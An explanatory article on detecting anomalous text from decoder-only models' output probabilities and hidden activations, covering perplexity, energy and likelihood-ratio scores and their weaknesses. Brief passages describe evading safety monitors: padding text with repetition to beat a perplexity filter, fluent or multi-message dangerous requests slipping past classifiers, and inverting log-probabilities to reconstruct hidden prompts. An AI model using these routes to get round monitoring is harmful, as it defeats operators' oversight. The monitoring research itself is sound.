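# Detecting Anomalous Text from the Internal Activations of Decoder-Only Language Models

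## What is an anomaly, and what can be read from a decoder-only model?

A decoder-only language model, such as GPT-2, OPT or Llama, is a neural network that reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. For each prediction, the model computes a series of long lists of numbers, one per layer, called activations or hidden states. It turns the last list into probabilities for the next piece of text.

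Anomaly detection is the task of picking out items that do not resemble the normal ones. A text anomaly detector can run text through a decoder-only model and examine either the final probabilities or the activations that precede them. The operator of a banking assistant may use such a detector to turn away questions unrelated to banking, and a safety team may use one to notice a new form of misuse before anyone has described it.

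### The reference set

An anomaly detector needs a reference set, a collection of texts that its builder accepts as normal. The detector derives a description of normal text from this set. It gives each new text $x$ a score $s(x)$ that rises as the text departs from the description, and flags the text when $s(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Text from the same source as the reference set is in-distribution, while text from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD) and counts as an anomaly.

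An anomaly detector does not need examples of anomalies, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas et al., 2023) gives several reasons for working without them. Some faults are rare, so labelled examples are expensive to collect. Language changes, and the faults change with it. Labelling harmful text also distresses the people who do it. However, the reference set has to be clean, because any anomaly in it becomes part of the definition of normal.

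In older work on small, specialised models, "in-distribution" meant "like the training data". That definition is of little use when the training data covers much of the web. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists books, news stories, Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles, mathematics problems and Reddit conversations among the sources of its roughly 180 billion tokens of training text. Nearly all ordinary English resembles something in that mixture. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) accordingly describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD as blurry for these models.

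The reference set determines whether a text is an anomaly. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats as in-distribution the narrower dataset used to fine-tune the model (train it further), such as a set of legal documents. If the reference set consists of contracts, a recipe is an anomaly, even though the model was trained on many recipes. Replacing the contracts with a cookbook would make a contract the anomaly, without any change to the model.

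Authors differ on whether anomaly detection is distinct from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "anomaly detection" only for subtle departures within a known class and "OOD detection" only for items outside every known class. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, treat the two terms as near-synonyms and equate OOD detection without class labels with the classical anomaly detection problem. The broader usage fits decoder-only models well because the reference texts often have no labels.

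Anomalous text can be harmless, like a sonnet sent to a tax helpline. A fraudulent request may not be anomalous if it is written like an everyday request.

### Four kinds of anomaly

The simplest kind of anomaly is text from another domain. In a common test, the reference set is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion group posts, and the anomalies are film reviews from IMDB. Researchers call such anomalies far-OOD because they differ from the reference set in subject, vocabulary and style. Near-OOD text comes from the same domain as the reference set but is of a kind absent from it. Zhang and colleagues build a far-OOD test by pairing two different datasets, and a near-OOD test by dividing one dataset by class and using some of the classes as the reference. Shaheen and Mendelson also divide single datasets by class, and theirs include news stories sorted by topic and short user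 requests sorted by intent. Near-OOD is the harder test because texts from different classes can share most of their surface features, as do, for example, a question about a lost bank card and one about a bank transfer.

False statements are a second kind of anomaly. Rateike and colleagues use true sentences such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" as their reference set and look for false ones such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The two sentences differ only in one name, so the detector cannot use style or topic to tell them apart.

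An anomaly can also lie in how the model arrives at its answer. Suppose a model normally solves arithmetic problems by calculation, but on one input it copies a number that someone planted in the prompt. The answer may be correct both times. Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to flag the copying from the model's internal workings, whether or not the answer is correct.

The last kind is an unsafe conversation of a type not seen before. For example, a safety team might have collected only examples of blunt requests for dangerous instructions, while a user obtains those instructions by spreading the request over twenty innocent-looking messages. A classifier trained on the team's examples may miss this conversation, but a detector with a reference set of ordinary conversations has a chance of catching it.

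### One sentence through the model

The false sentence "Surrey is a city in Kenya." can illustrate what a decoder-only model computes. The model in this example, OPT-6.7B, has 6.7 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine its behaviour), 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. By comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, which are the default settings in the *GPT-2* documentation for Hugging Face's software library.

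**Tokens.** A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. It treats a space as part of the token that follows, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. For simplicity, suppose the sentence about Surrey becomes seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

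**Embeddings.** The model looks up each token's vector in a learned table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sentence is now seven vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

**Layers.** Each layer adds something to these vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum, known as the residual stream. If $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, then layer $l$ performs two additions:

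$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\left(h_1^{l-1}, \ldots, h_i^{l-1}\right)$$

$$h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\left(m_i^{l}\right)$$

The first addition is attention, which moves information between tokens. For token $i$, the model computes a weight for each position up to and including $i$, scales the weights so that they sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. OPT-6.7B does this 32 times in parallel in every layer, with different learned transformations. Through attention, the vector at "Kenya" can carry information about "Surrey". The second addition comes from a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token's vector separately.

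**Logits and probabilities.** After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by another learned matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model produces such a distribution at every position, so at "in" it assigns some probability to "Kenya" as the next token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that occur in it.

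The sum in the attention step stops at position $i$ because a causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero, so a token's vector cannot depend on the words after it. The vector at "city" is the same whether the sentence continues "in Kenya" or "in Canada", where there is a city called Surrey. The falsehood can therefore affect only the vectors at "Kenya" and the full stop, and a detector that reads only earlier tokens gets no information about it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the last token is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

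### Where a detector can read, and what access it needs

A detector can read this computation at two places: the hidden states and the output probabilities.

An activation-based score uses the hidden states. One example is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average reference vector relative to the usual spread. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a reason to use hidden states: they make up the residual stream, the only channel through which the parts of the model pass information to one another across layers and positions. A simple distance may still fail to detect that information.

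An output-based score uses the model's next-token probabilities or logits. Perplexity, for instance, measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average under the model. The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that a general model and a fine-tuned model assign to the same text.

The two kinds of score start from very different amounts of data. Hugging Face's library can return the embeddings and the output of every layer, which for OPT-6.7B is 33 vectors, or 135,168 numbers, per token. The seven-token sentence about Surrey produces almost 950,000 numbers. A perplexity calculation on the same sentence needs only six numbers, one probability for each token after the first. The hidden states give a detector far more to work with, but it must find the useful part using a limited reference set.

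The two kinds of score also require different access to the model. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them. An output-based score requires only an interface that returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above) for the text the user submits, not just for the text the model generates. Someone who has the weights can compute both kinds of score. Someone who uses a hosted model over the internet can usually compute at most the output-based kind, and can compute neither if the interface returns only text.

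This explains why so much of the research uses old models. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, ending with the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Meta released OPT in 2022, when outsiders could use some large models through paid interfaces but could not examine their weights. It published the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest, with 175 billion, to researchers on request. Both families are far weaker than the models of 2026, but anyone can still download the published weights and inspect every layer. The basic design has also lasted. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a teaching tool built around GPT-2, partly because GPT-2's architecture resembles that of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses newer open-weight families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. A result on GPT-2 or OPT shows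 that a method can work, but it needs repeating on newer models before anyone relies on it.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector by running it on a mixture of texts labeled normal or anomalous and comparing its scores with the labels. The invented example below has six normal texts and four anomalies. A higher score means "more anomalous".

| Text | Score | True label |
|---|---|---|
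| 1 | 9.1 | anomaly |
| 2 | 8.4 | anomaly |
| 3 | 7.7 | normal |
| 4 | 6.9 | anomaly |
| 5 | 5.2 | normal |
| 6 | 4.8 | normal |
| 7 | 4.1 | normal |
| 8 | 3.6 | anomaly |
| 9 | 2.5 | normal |
| 10 | 1.3 | normal |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags texts 1 to 5. Three of these five texts are anomalies, so precision is 60%. There are four anomalies in total, so recall is 75%. Raising the threshold to 8 increases precision to 100% and lowers recall to 50%.

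Neither recall nor precision means much alone. Rateike and colleagues tested a classifier on the activations of BERT, an older model that is not decoder-only, using a test set in which 10% of the sentences were false. At one layer the classifier had a recall of 73%, but it had flagged 74% of all the sentences, so its precision was about 10%, no better than flagging at random.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The table's four anomalies and six normal texts form 24 pairs. Texts 1 and 2 each outscore all six normal texts, text 4 outscores five, and text 8 outscores two. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

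FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that keeps 95% of the positive class, and papers differ on which class is positive. Lang and colleagues treat in-distribution text as positive. With only six normal texts, keeping at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must lie just above 7.7. Anomalous texts 4 and 8 then pass as normal, and FPR95 is two out of four, or 50%. If anomalies are the positive class, the threshold must catch all four, so it must lie just below 3.6. The detector then wrongly flags normal texts 3, 5, 6 and 7, and FPR95 is four out of six, or 67%. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

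AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is when anomalies are rare. Suppose we run the detector above, with its threshold of 5, on 10,000 texts, 100 of which are anomalies. At the same rates, it catches 75 anomalies and wrongly flags 3,300 of the 9,900 normal texts. Its AUROC is still 0.79, but only about 2% of the texts it flags are anomalies.

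## How do output probabilities flag unusual text, and where do they mislead?

A language model gives ordinary text a higher probability than gibberish, so the simplest anomaly score is a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. The log-probability of a text $x$ with $T$ tokens is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The sequence likelihood score is $-\log p(x)$, which rises as the text becomes less probable. Each token adds its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats, so a token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.0045% has about 10.

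Perplexity takes the average surprisal instead of the total and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log p(x)\right)$$

A text with a perplexity of 20 is as surprising, on average, as a series of blind picks among 20 equally likely tokens.

Next-token entropy depends on the model's whole distribution at a position, and not on the token that follows:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

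Here $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$. For the three-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83 nats, and an even split would give the maximum of 1.10. A detector can average the entropy over all positions. A position can have low entropy but high surprisal. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "England" after "Surrey is a city in", the entropy is low whatever the next word is, but the surprisal is high if that word is "Kenya".

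### Scores borrowed from classifiers

Two other common scores come from work on classifiers, which choose among $K$ fixed classes and compute a logit $z_k$ for each. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the most likely class, $\max_k p_k$. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce a lower maximum. They also warned against reading it as a degree of confidence. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

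The energy score uses the logits before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Higher energy indicates more anomalous text. The general formula has a temperature parameter, set here to 1. Energy depends on the overall height of the logits, which the softmax cancels out. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, while logits of 7, 6 and 5 give an energy of −7.41, even though both sets give the same probabilities and therefore the same MSP and entropy.

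That height can be informative because training tends to lower the energy of the training inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier whose MSP was 1.0 for a normal picture and 0.99 for a foreign one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. At a threshold that kept 95% of normal images, replacing MSP with energy cut the share of foreign images accepted from 51% to 33% across six foreign image collections. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections.

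Energy also requires more access than the other scores. Someone who has only log-probabilities cannot compute it, because the softmax removes the quantity that energy measures.

A decoder-only model assigns probabilities to tokens in its vocabulary, not to a list of classes. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) therefore had LLaMA models write the class name after the input. At the position where the name begins, they used only the probabilities and logits for the first token of each class name. For a choice between "positive" and "negative", these tokens might be "posi" and "negative". MSP is the larger of the two probabilities, and energy combines the two logits. If two class names start with the same token, as "positive" and "position" may, one must be renamed before fine-tuning, for example to "location".

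Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, adapted the scores to translation and dialogue models, whose output is free text. They treated each generated token as a classification over the whole vocabulary and averaged over the $T$ tokens generated:

$$\overline{\mathrm{MSP}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_v p_{t,v} \qquad \overline{E} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_v e^{z_{t,v}}$$

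The average MSP uses only the top token's probability at each step. The average energy uses every logit but is insensitive to how the total is divided among the tokens. Darrin and colleagues also found that the best softmax temperature for these two scores varied with the kind of anomaly, which makes it hard to choose a temperature for a detector that has to work on unseen anomalies.

A more basic limitation of the class-name version of MSP is that it measures uncertainty about the label, and an anomalous text can still clearly fit a label. For example, a glowing restaurant review is as clearly "positive" as a glowing film review. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier (not a decoder-only model) with the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2. With sentences from film reviews as the reference set and Yelp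 business reviews as the anomalies, MSP had an AUROC of 0.58 and perplexity 0.99. MSP did better, at 0.79 against 0.60, when the reference set was news on five topics and the anomalies were news on other topics. A new topic makes the label uncertain, but the vocabulary and style may be much the same as in the reference news.

### Length and dilution

Sequence likelihood is a poor anomaly score when texts differ in length, because every extra token adds surprisal, however ordinary the token is. An odd sentence of 5 tokens at 4 nats each totals 20 nats, while a normal text of 100 tokens at 3 nats each totals 300, so the score ranks the odd sentence as far more normal.

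Arora and colleagues used paragraph-length IMDB film reviews as the reference set and film reviews of one or two sentences as the anomalies. The raw log-probability had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of reviews in the wrong order. If the two datasets were swapped, the same score would appear to work very well, but only because the anomalies would then be the longer texts. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal with the much larger Llama 2 and Mistral models.

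Averaging the score over tokens corrects the ranking. The odd sentence now scores 4 and the normal text 3, which correspond to perplexities of 55 and 20. In the test with IMDB as the reference set, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.97.

Average surprisal is less reliable for short texts, though. If token surprisal in normal text has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3, and we treat tokens as independent, then the average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.3. A normal text of that length will rarely average 4 or more. Over 5 tokens the standard deviation is 1.3, so a normal sentence will often reach 4 by chance.

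Averaging also creates a new problem, because it dilutes a short anomaly inside a long text. If 3 tokens out of 100 have a surprisal of 10 nats and the other 97 have 3, the average is

$$\frac{3 \times 10 + 97 \times 3}{100} = 3.21$$

The three strange tokens raise the average from 3.00 to 3.21 and the perplexity from 20 to 25, well within the normal variation between texts. Arora and colleagues tested small changes of this kind on pairs of sentences from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44 when the anomaly was a spelling error in one word and 0.42 when it was the added phrase "and true is true".

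Scoring a text by its most surprising token, rather than by the average, can flag normal text, because normal text also contains surprising tokens, such as surnames and part numbers, and longer texts contain more of them. Darrin and colleagues tried the minimum, maximum and standard deviation in place of the average when scoring generated text, and reported no useful results from any of them.

### Text that is too easy to predict

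Some anomalies have a lower perplexity than normal text. When Arora and colleagues appended "and true is true" five times to sentence pairs, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.20. After one or two repetitions the model can predict the rest almost perfectly, which lowers the text's average perplexity. The AUROC was 0.05 for pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite. Someone can therefore get past a perplexity filter by padding a text with repetition.

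Text does not have to be repetitive to benefit from this. If a model has the distribution $p$ and foreign text comes from a source with the distribution $q$, the expected surprisal of a foreign text has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log p(x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the foreign source, or how unpredictable its text is even to a perfect model of that source. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the extra surprisal from using the wrong model, and it is never negative. Anomaly detection needs the second term, but perplexity combines the two. Suppose the reference set consists of chatty forum posts, at 3.5 nats per token, and the anomalies are standard legal notices. The notices might have an entropy of 1.5 nats per token, plus 1.2 nats of extra surprisal because the model fits forum posts better. Their total of 2.7 is below 3.5, so perplexity ranks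 the notices, which are fluent but from the wrong domain, as more normal than the forum posts.

The best-known demonstration comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the average surprisal of new images in bits per dimension (one colour value of one pixel). Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like them, averaged only 2.39. The house numbers were easier to predict than even the model's own training images, which averaged 3.39. This reversal appeared in three families of generative model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as GPT-2 predicts text token by token. It did not appear when a model was trained on house numbers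 and tested on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that it is not paradoxical for a model to score foreign data as more likely than normal data, and that this has little to do with neural networks. Suppose the normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model has learned that curve perfectly, and the foreign data follow a much narrower bell curve with the same mean. The foreign points then cluster at the peak of the model's curve, where the density is highest, so on average they score as more likely than normal points. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in roughly this way, with a similar average and less variety.

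The effect is stronger in many dimensions. A high-dimensional bell curve has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance away. Endlessly repeated text is similar, since each token is highly probable but people hardly ever write that way.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to background statistics, the features that normal and foreign data share. They trained a sequence model on DNA from known bacteria and tested it on DNA from bacteria discovered later. The log-likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.63 because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in the DNA, which is a poor guide to whether a species is new. In text, the background includes common function words such as "the" and "of", which account for much of a text's length and are about equally easy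 to predict in any domain.

Language models that are not decoder-only share this weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a summariser trained on BBC articles gave lower perplexity to its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. A safety monitor that relies on perplexity can also miss dangerous requests that are fluently written.

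### The likelihood ratio

A perplexity detector flags text that is improbable under the normal source, regardless of how probable it is under any other source. Suppose normal texts have the distribution $p_{\text{in}}$, anomalies have the distribution $p_{\text{out}}$, and both are known. A detector can be described by the set $R$ of texts it flags. Its false positive rate is $p_{\text{in}}(R)$, the probability that it flags a normal text, and its recall is $p_{\text{out}}(R)$, the probability that it flags an anomaly.

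The best detector for a given false positive rate follows from a budgeting argument. Flagging a text $x$ uses up $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of the allowed false positives and adds $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to recall. The sensible policy is to flag the texts with the most recall per unit of false positives, which means those with the highest likelihood ratio:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

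The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, makes this exact. Let $R^*$ contain every text with $S(x) > \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ uses the whole budget, and let $R$ be any other set that stays within the budget. Texts in $R^*$ but not in $R$ have $p_{\text{out}}(x) > \tau\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Texts in $R$ but not in $R^*$ have $p_{\text{out}}(x) \le \tau\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Texts in both sets cancel, so

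$$p_{\text{out}}(R^*) - p_{\text{out}}(R) \;\ge\; \tau\left[p_{\text{in}}(R^*) - p_{\text{in}}(R)\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

At a fixed false positive rate, no other test catches more anomalies than the likelihood ratio. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this holds at every false positive rate, so the likelihood ratio also gives the best possible AUROC and FPR95.

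The ratio also yields the probability that a text is an anomaly, if the share $\alpha$ of anomalies in the traffic is known. Zhang and Wischik derive it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, S(x)}}$$

If 1% of texts are anomalous, a text that is 50 times likelier under $p_{\text{out}}$ than under $p_{\text{in}}$ has only a 34% chance of being anomalous.

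In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so every detector of this kind needs a stand-in. The simplest is a constant, which treats all texts as equally likely anomalies. The ratio is then a constant divided by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which ranks texts exactly as raw likelihood does. A raw likelihood detector therefore implicitly assumes that $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform. For texts of a given length, sampling from a uniform distribution means picking every token at random with equal probability, which almost always produces gibberish. Raw likelihood is thus the right score for catching gibberish but a poor one for catching a fluent legal notice.

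Zhang and colleagues propose a general pretrained model as a better stand-in. The anomalies that reach a deployed system are mostly human language, and a model trained on a large part of the web approximates the distribution of human language. For $p_{\text{in}}$ they fine-tune the same model on the reference set. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into one difference per token:

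$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log p_{\text{general}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A function word that both models find easy contributes almost nothing, and neither does a rare surname that both find hard. The background statistics that misled the bacterial model largely cancel. Ren and colleagues had obtained a similar cancellation by training the second model on DNA in which they had replaced some letters, typically 10% to 20%, at random.

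One might object that the general model has also seen plenty of normal text, so its distribution is not really that of the anomalies. This does no harm to the ranking. If a share $w$ of the general distribution is normal text and the rest comes from the true $p_{\text{out}}$, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{general}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = w + (1-w)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The right-hand side rises whenever the true ratio rises, so both rank the texts in the same order. The weakness is that future anomalies may not resemble the rest of the general model's training text. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well one stand-in can represent many kinds of anomaly.

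*FLatS* (2023) instead uses a public corpus such as Wikipedia as a source of substitute anomalies. Zhang and Wischik show that several corrections to likelihood are implicitly ratios, including one for images that adjusts the likelihood by the size of the compressed file. Its implicit $p_{\text{out}}$ assigns higher probability to inputs that compress well. Applied to text, such a correction should counteract the advantage that perplexity gives to repetition.

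### What the ratio catches and what it misses

In the invented example below, the reference set consists of ordinary text messages, and each text has 20 tokens.

| Text | Fine-tuned model, nats per token | Perplexity (fine-tuned) | General model, nats per token | Log ratio for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 3.0 | 20 | 4.0 | −20 |
| Passage from a software licence | 2.5 | 12 | 1.8 | +14 |
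| Deliberately misspelt spam | 6.0 | 403 | 7.0 | −20 |

Perplexity ranks the licence as more normal than the ordinary message because licences are formulaic. The likelihood ratio between the general model and the fine-tuned model corrects this. The general model assigns the licence a log-probability that is higher by 0.7 nats per token, which gives a log ratio of +14 nats over 20 tokens.

Perplexity works better than the ratio on the misspelt spam. The spam's perplexity is enormous, but the general model assigns the misspellings probabilities at least as low as the fine-tuned model does, and the ratio comes out the same as for the ordinary message. The ratio fails here because it assumes that anomalies are normal human language. Zhang and colleagues found that raw likelihood beat the ratio on a collection of spam text messages, and they attribute this to words that spammers misspell on purpose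 to evade filters. They give a similar explanation for a collection of emails full of machine-written header lines. The uniform $p_{\text{out}}$ is more accurate for such data. When they had examples of spam, they could fine-tune the stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$ on them, but the detector then needed labelled anomalies.

Text length can also distort the log ratio, because the ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning improves prediction by 1 nat per token on normal text and by 0.1 nats per token on a closely related anomaly. A normal text of 5 tokens then has a log ratio of −5, and an anomaly of 100 tokens has −10, so the anomaly looks more normal. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects the order, but it can dilute the signal from a short anomalous passage in a long text.

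Very short texts may not contain enough evidence for either version. Zhang and colleagues found that, for questions put to specialised assistants, the ratio for the question alone often did worse than guessing. They had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer as well. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems calculated 60% of 50 states. An answer like that gives a detector much more evidence than the question does, but the system has to generate it before deciding whether to reject the question.

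## Why would activations carry a signal that output scores miss?

At each position, perplexity reduces a hidden state of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single probability. An activation-based score is worth using only if this discards information that would help detect anomalous text.

### From the final hidden state to the logits

After the last layer, GPT-2 and OPT normalise the final vector, which discards its average and its overall size. Call the result $h$ and its length $d$. The model then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row for each vocabulary token:

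$$z = Wh$$

The smallest GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into about 50,000 logits, and OPT-6.7B turns 4,096 numbers into about as many. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that the logits can vary in at most $d$ independent directions, however large the vocabulary, and that the same limit applies to the probabilities.

The multiplication therefore spreads the hidden state over far more numbers than it needs, and someone who sees enough of them can reverse it. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, do this by subtracting one token's log-probability from another's, which cancels the softmax's normalising constant:

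$$\log p_v - \log p_u = (w_v - w_u) \cdot h$$

Here $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. $d$ such differences give $d$ linear equations for the $d$ numbers in $h$, and these have a single solution if they are independent. For example, suppose $h$ is (2, 1) and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of 0.67/0.09 and 0.24/0.09 are about 2 and 1, which are the two numbers in $h$.

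Someone who does not know $W$ can still recover $h$ up to a linear transformation. Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277 log-probabilities would be enough. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the recovered vectors. It reproduced 24% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly from the probabilities at one position, and 51% from those at 64 positions. The full output of a decoder-only model therefore contains a great deal of information about its input.

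### What a single number leaves out

Most of the information loss happens afterwards, when a detector reduces the logits to one score. *PR-OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, includes a relevant experiment. Two small Qwen models reread their own responses from attempts at a text-based game about household tasks. The responses stayed the same, but the text before them contained advice about either the same attempt or a different one. The researchers trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs, to tell which advice the model had read.

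Probes on the final layer's hidden states were right 66% of the time for one model and 70% for the other, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on output scores did no better than 52%, whether they used the log-probability of the response token, the log-probabilities of 64 likely tokens, or a random compression of all the probabilities into 256 numbers. The full distribution very probably does contain the information, since the logits nearly determine the final hidden state, and Li and colleagues warn that their results do not prove otherwise. The compression mixed raw probabilities, so a few likely tokens may have obscured small changes in thousands of unlikely ones.

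In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) varied the number of logits they examined. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. The two highest logits revealed mainly things that affected the answer, such as the amount of noise added to the image. Larger sets of logits also revealed the sphere's size and material, which were not part of the question. In some cases they revealed as much as a compressed version of the hidden states from all layers, but the full hidden states revealed the most.

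An output-based detector that used enough logits to recover the final hidden state could compete with one that reads that state directly. It could even compute the same Mahalanobis distance, because applying the same invertible linear transformation to every vector does not change that distance. But Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces return only the top 20 logits, and the usual output-based scores use even less.

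### What the earlier layers add

The last layer's vector at each token is used only to predict the next token. Later tokens can draw on the outputs of all earlier layers through attention, so a vector in a middle layer can contribute to the prediction of every later token in the text. For example, the next word after "in accordance" is nearly always "with", whether the text is a contract or a newspaper article. Encoding the document type in the final vector at that position would do little to improve the prediction, but later words may depend on the document type.

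Experimental results mostly support this reasoning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including the decoder-only families Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective.

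Several kinds of property show up in these layers:

- **Subject.** Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, gave four decoder-only models questions on mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities. They measured only the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's last-token vector, and even this crude summary separated the subjects. The separation largely survived fine-tuning.
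- **Style.** *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) compares texts by different authors on six aspects of style, such as tone and syntax. Most of them were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers.
- **Facts.** *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that intermediate layers already encode factual attributes, while the later layers turn them into words.

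Shaheen and Mendelson compared texts inside Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They took the ten strongest features of each text. Two texts from the same domain shared few of these features in the early layers and most of them in the middle layers. In the late layers, the features became more specific to the individual text. A detector needs a description that fits all normal texts, so the middle layers look promising.

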